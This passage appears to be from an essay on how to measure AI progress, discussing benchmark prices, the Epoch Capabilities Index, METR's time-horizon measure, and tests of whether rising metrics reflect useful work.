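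Cheaper AI answers don't lower the cost of the other work a task requires. Suppose a report costs $1 to produce with AI and $20 in an expert's time to check. If the AI price falls 13-fold, the total falls from $21 to $20.08, or by 4 percent. The saving would be far larger if the expert no longer needed to check the report, but that depends on reliability, which the price of a benchmark score doesn't measure.

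Relative ratings have no maximum either. In the chess formula, each tenfold rise in the odds of winning adds 400 points. The Epoch Capabilities Index similarly combines the results of many benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. But a point has no meaning outside the scale, and the rating depends on which benchmarks are included. If all of them become too easy, the index can no longer distinguish between the best models.

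### Whether a rising measure tracks anything of value

A skeptic could object that an analyst can always find some measure that is still improving, and so never has to admit that progress has slowed. When efficiency stalls, the analyst can switch to cost, and when accuracy stalls, to the odds of a correct answer. The objection has some force, because if a system halves its errors every year, those odds keep rising even after the remaining errors are too rare to matter.

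One way to test a measure is to ask who would pay to improve it if nothing else changed. Anyone buying electricity would pay for cheaper solar power. An aircraft designer would pay a lot for a lighter motor, but a factory that bolts its motors to the floor would pay much less, which helps explain why motor makers could let weight rise again after 2000. By this test, measures of finished work are better than ratings for AI.

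Gains on one measure can come at the expense of another, so it is useful to check what got worse. In the 1960s and 1970s, manufacturers made motors lighter and cheaper partly by letting them waste more electricity, so weight and price alone overstated the progress. Similarly, a falling price per AI answer is good news only if the answers are as reliable as before.

A measure chosen in advance is more convincing than one picked afterward, because anyone who searches through a hundred measures will find a few that are rising. METR proposed the time horizon in March 2025, so the rapid growth since then is stronger evidence than the trend METR fitted to earlier models. METR's changes to the tasks weaken this evidence somewhat.

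The most demanding test of a measure is whether it predicts results that didn't go into it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of employees. METR's November update found models weaker at judgment than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results show that high ratings and long horizons don't guarantee good work of every kind. But a pass-or-fail standard can miss progress, since a model that improves from terrible to nearly acceptable still fails.

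A measure closer to what people want can rise faster than a raw technical one. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the amount of arithmetic that chips worldwide could perform grew 2.6-fold. Running agents also depends on memory and the connections between chips, which a count of arithmetic operations leaves out.

Researchers can also measure the human time that AI saves. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared two AI models, so it didn't measure the time saved over working without AI. A program's running time is also much easier to judge than the quality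 of most research.
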